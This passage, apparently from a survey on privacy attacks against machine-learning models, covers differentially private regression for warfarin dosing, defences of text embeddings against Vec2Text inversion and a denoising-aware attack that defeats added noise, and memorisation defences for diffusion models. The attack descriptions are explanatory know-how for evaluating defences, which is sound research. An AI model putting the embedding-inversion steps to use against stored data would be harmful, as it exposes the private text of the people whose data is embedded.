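where x_ij is feature j of person i and w_j is that feature's weight. The private data enter only through the sums over people. The method adds random noise to these sums and then finds the weights that minimise the noisy loss. The noise has scale Δ/ε, where Δ is a limit on how much replacing one person's record can change the sums in total.

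This treats every feature alike, although the attacker may want only one of them. Wang, Si and Wu (2015), in *Regression Model Fitting under Differential Privacy and Model Inversion Attack*, put more noise on the terms that contain the sensitive feature's weight and less on the rest. If those terms account for a share s of Δ, the two groups get

ε_other = ε / (1 − s + γs) and ε_sensitive = γ · ε_other

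where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The model as a whole still satisfies ε-differential privacy.

If ε is 1, s is 0.4 and γ is ¼, then ε_other is 1.43 and ε_sensitive is 0.36. Compared with an equal split, the noise on the sensitive terms is 2.8 times as large, and the noise on the others is 30% smaller. The model relies less on the sensitive feature, and the attacker learns less from its predictions.

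Wang and colleagues report that this prevents inversion while keeping the model useful. But the graphs of attack accuracy in the longer account, *Preserving Differential Privacy in Complex Data Analysis* (Wang, 2015), are for logistic regression, which is a classifier despite its name. In theory the method applies to linear regression, but these results don't show how it would perform on a dosing model. Warfarin would be a hard case, because the genotype is both the secret and one of the most useful predictors.

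Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) returned to the warfarin data in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, this time aiming for a private model accurate enough to use. Their method trains the model with weight decay and a limit on the size of the weights, then adds noise to the trained weights. Those constraints limit how much one patient's data can change the weights, so the method needs less noise.

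It worked much better as a dosing model. At ε = 0.2, the squared error was 1.82, compared with 22.57 for the functional mechanism, and the simulated risks of stroke, bleeding and death were also lower. But attack accuracy on VKORC1 rose from 35% to 45%. An attacker who always guesses the most common genotype gets about 35%. Similarly, at ε = 0.5, training on 90% of the available data instead of 10% reduced the error from 5.05 to 2.9 but raised attack accuracy from 36% to 40%.

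Wu and colleagues argue that this will happen whenever the best possible model is vulnerable to inversion. A better private method produces a model closer to the best possible one, although its formal guarantee is just as strong.

### Protecting text embeddings

The simplest defence for a stored embedding is to add Gaussian noise to it, which was proposed along with the Vec2Text attack. According to *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate badly disrupts Vec2Text but barely affects search results.

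Vec2Text is especially sensitive to noise because it works by comparing embeddings. If the attacker can query only the noisy system, the target embedding and the embedding of each guess both contain noise, so their difference has twice the noise variance of either one. As the guesses improve, the real difference shrinks and noise makes up more of the measured difference.

The denoising network h in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* gets around this. The attacker has no clean embeddings to train it on, but for Gaussian noise a known formula estimates its error on a noisy embedding y without them:

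‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

Here d is the number of coordinates and σ is the noise level. The term div h(y) measures how closely the output follows small changes in the input. For a network that copies its input, the first term is zero and the second is 2dσ², so the estimate is dσ², exactly the noise left in the output. The attacker can estimate σ to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times.

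With this step, the BLEU score of the recovered texts was about 154% higher than that of Vec2Text on noisy embeddings. Because this gain is relative to a very weak attack, many of the reconstructions could still be poor. Still, the gain means that noise doesn't necessarily protect the text just because ordinary Vec2Text fails.

Adding more noise to the embeddings would protect them better, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that search tolerates only small amounts. *TextCrafter* (2025) instead trains a private network to shape the noise, using a classifier that recognises personal information. Stronger noise can still reduce the accuracy of any model that uses the embeddings.

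Another proposed defence is to multiply all of a user's embeddings by a secret number. This looks weak if the embeddings normally have a fixed length, because scaling doesn't change a vector's direction and the attacker can restore the usual length.

*Transform Before You Query* (2025) passes embeddings through a learned transformation. Against Vec2Text, this cut ROUGE-L, a measure of word sequences shared with the original text, to between 16% and 30% of its previous value. Search recall, the share of relevant documents found, fell by only about 1%. Transformations that fitted the original embeddings more closely also let the attacker recover more of the text. As with noise, an attacker who can collect transformed embeddings of known texts and train on them is a harder test of the defence.

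### Vision-language and diffusion models

A vision-language model scores tokens much as a classifier scores classes, so its developer could apply negative label smoothing to each token of a customer's name. The model might then name strangers with great confidence, as the face recognisers did. The developer could also apply random erasing to the input photographs, whatever form the model's output takes. But a frozen vision encoder can't adapt to the erased images, so its internal features wouldn't change in the way Tran and colleagues describe. Both they and Struppek and colleagues experimented on classifiers, so the size of either defence's effect on a vision-language model is unknown.

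Diffusion models need different defences because their training images are examples of what they should output. If a developer erased squares from these images or blended pairs of them, the model would learn to generate images with missing squares or blended content.

Developers can instead remove duplicates from the training data. This should reduce memorisation, since most of the Stable Diffusion images recovered in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had many near-copies. The protection is incomplete, because Webster still found memorisation in systems trained without duplicates, and some images recovered from Imagen had no duplicates in its training data.

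Differential privacy suits this problem better than it suits the warfarin attack, because a model can copy a photograph only if that photograph was in its training data. But duplicates weaken the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1. For a photograph that appears 100 times, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a developer who relies on differential privacy also needs to remove duplicates.
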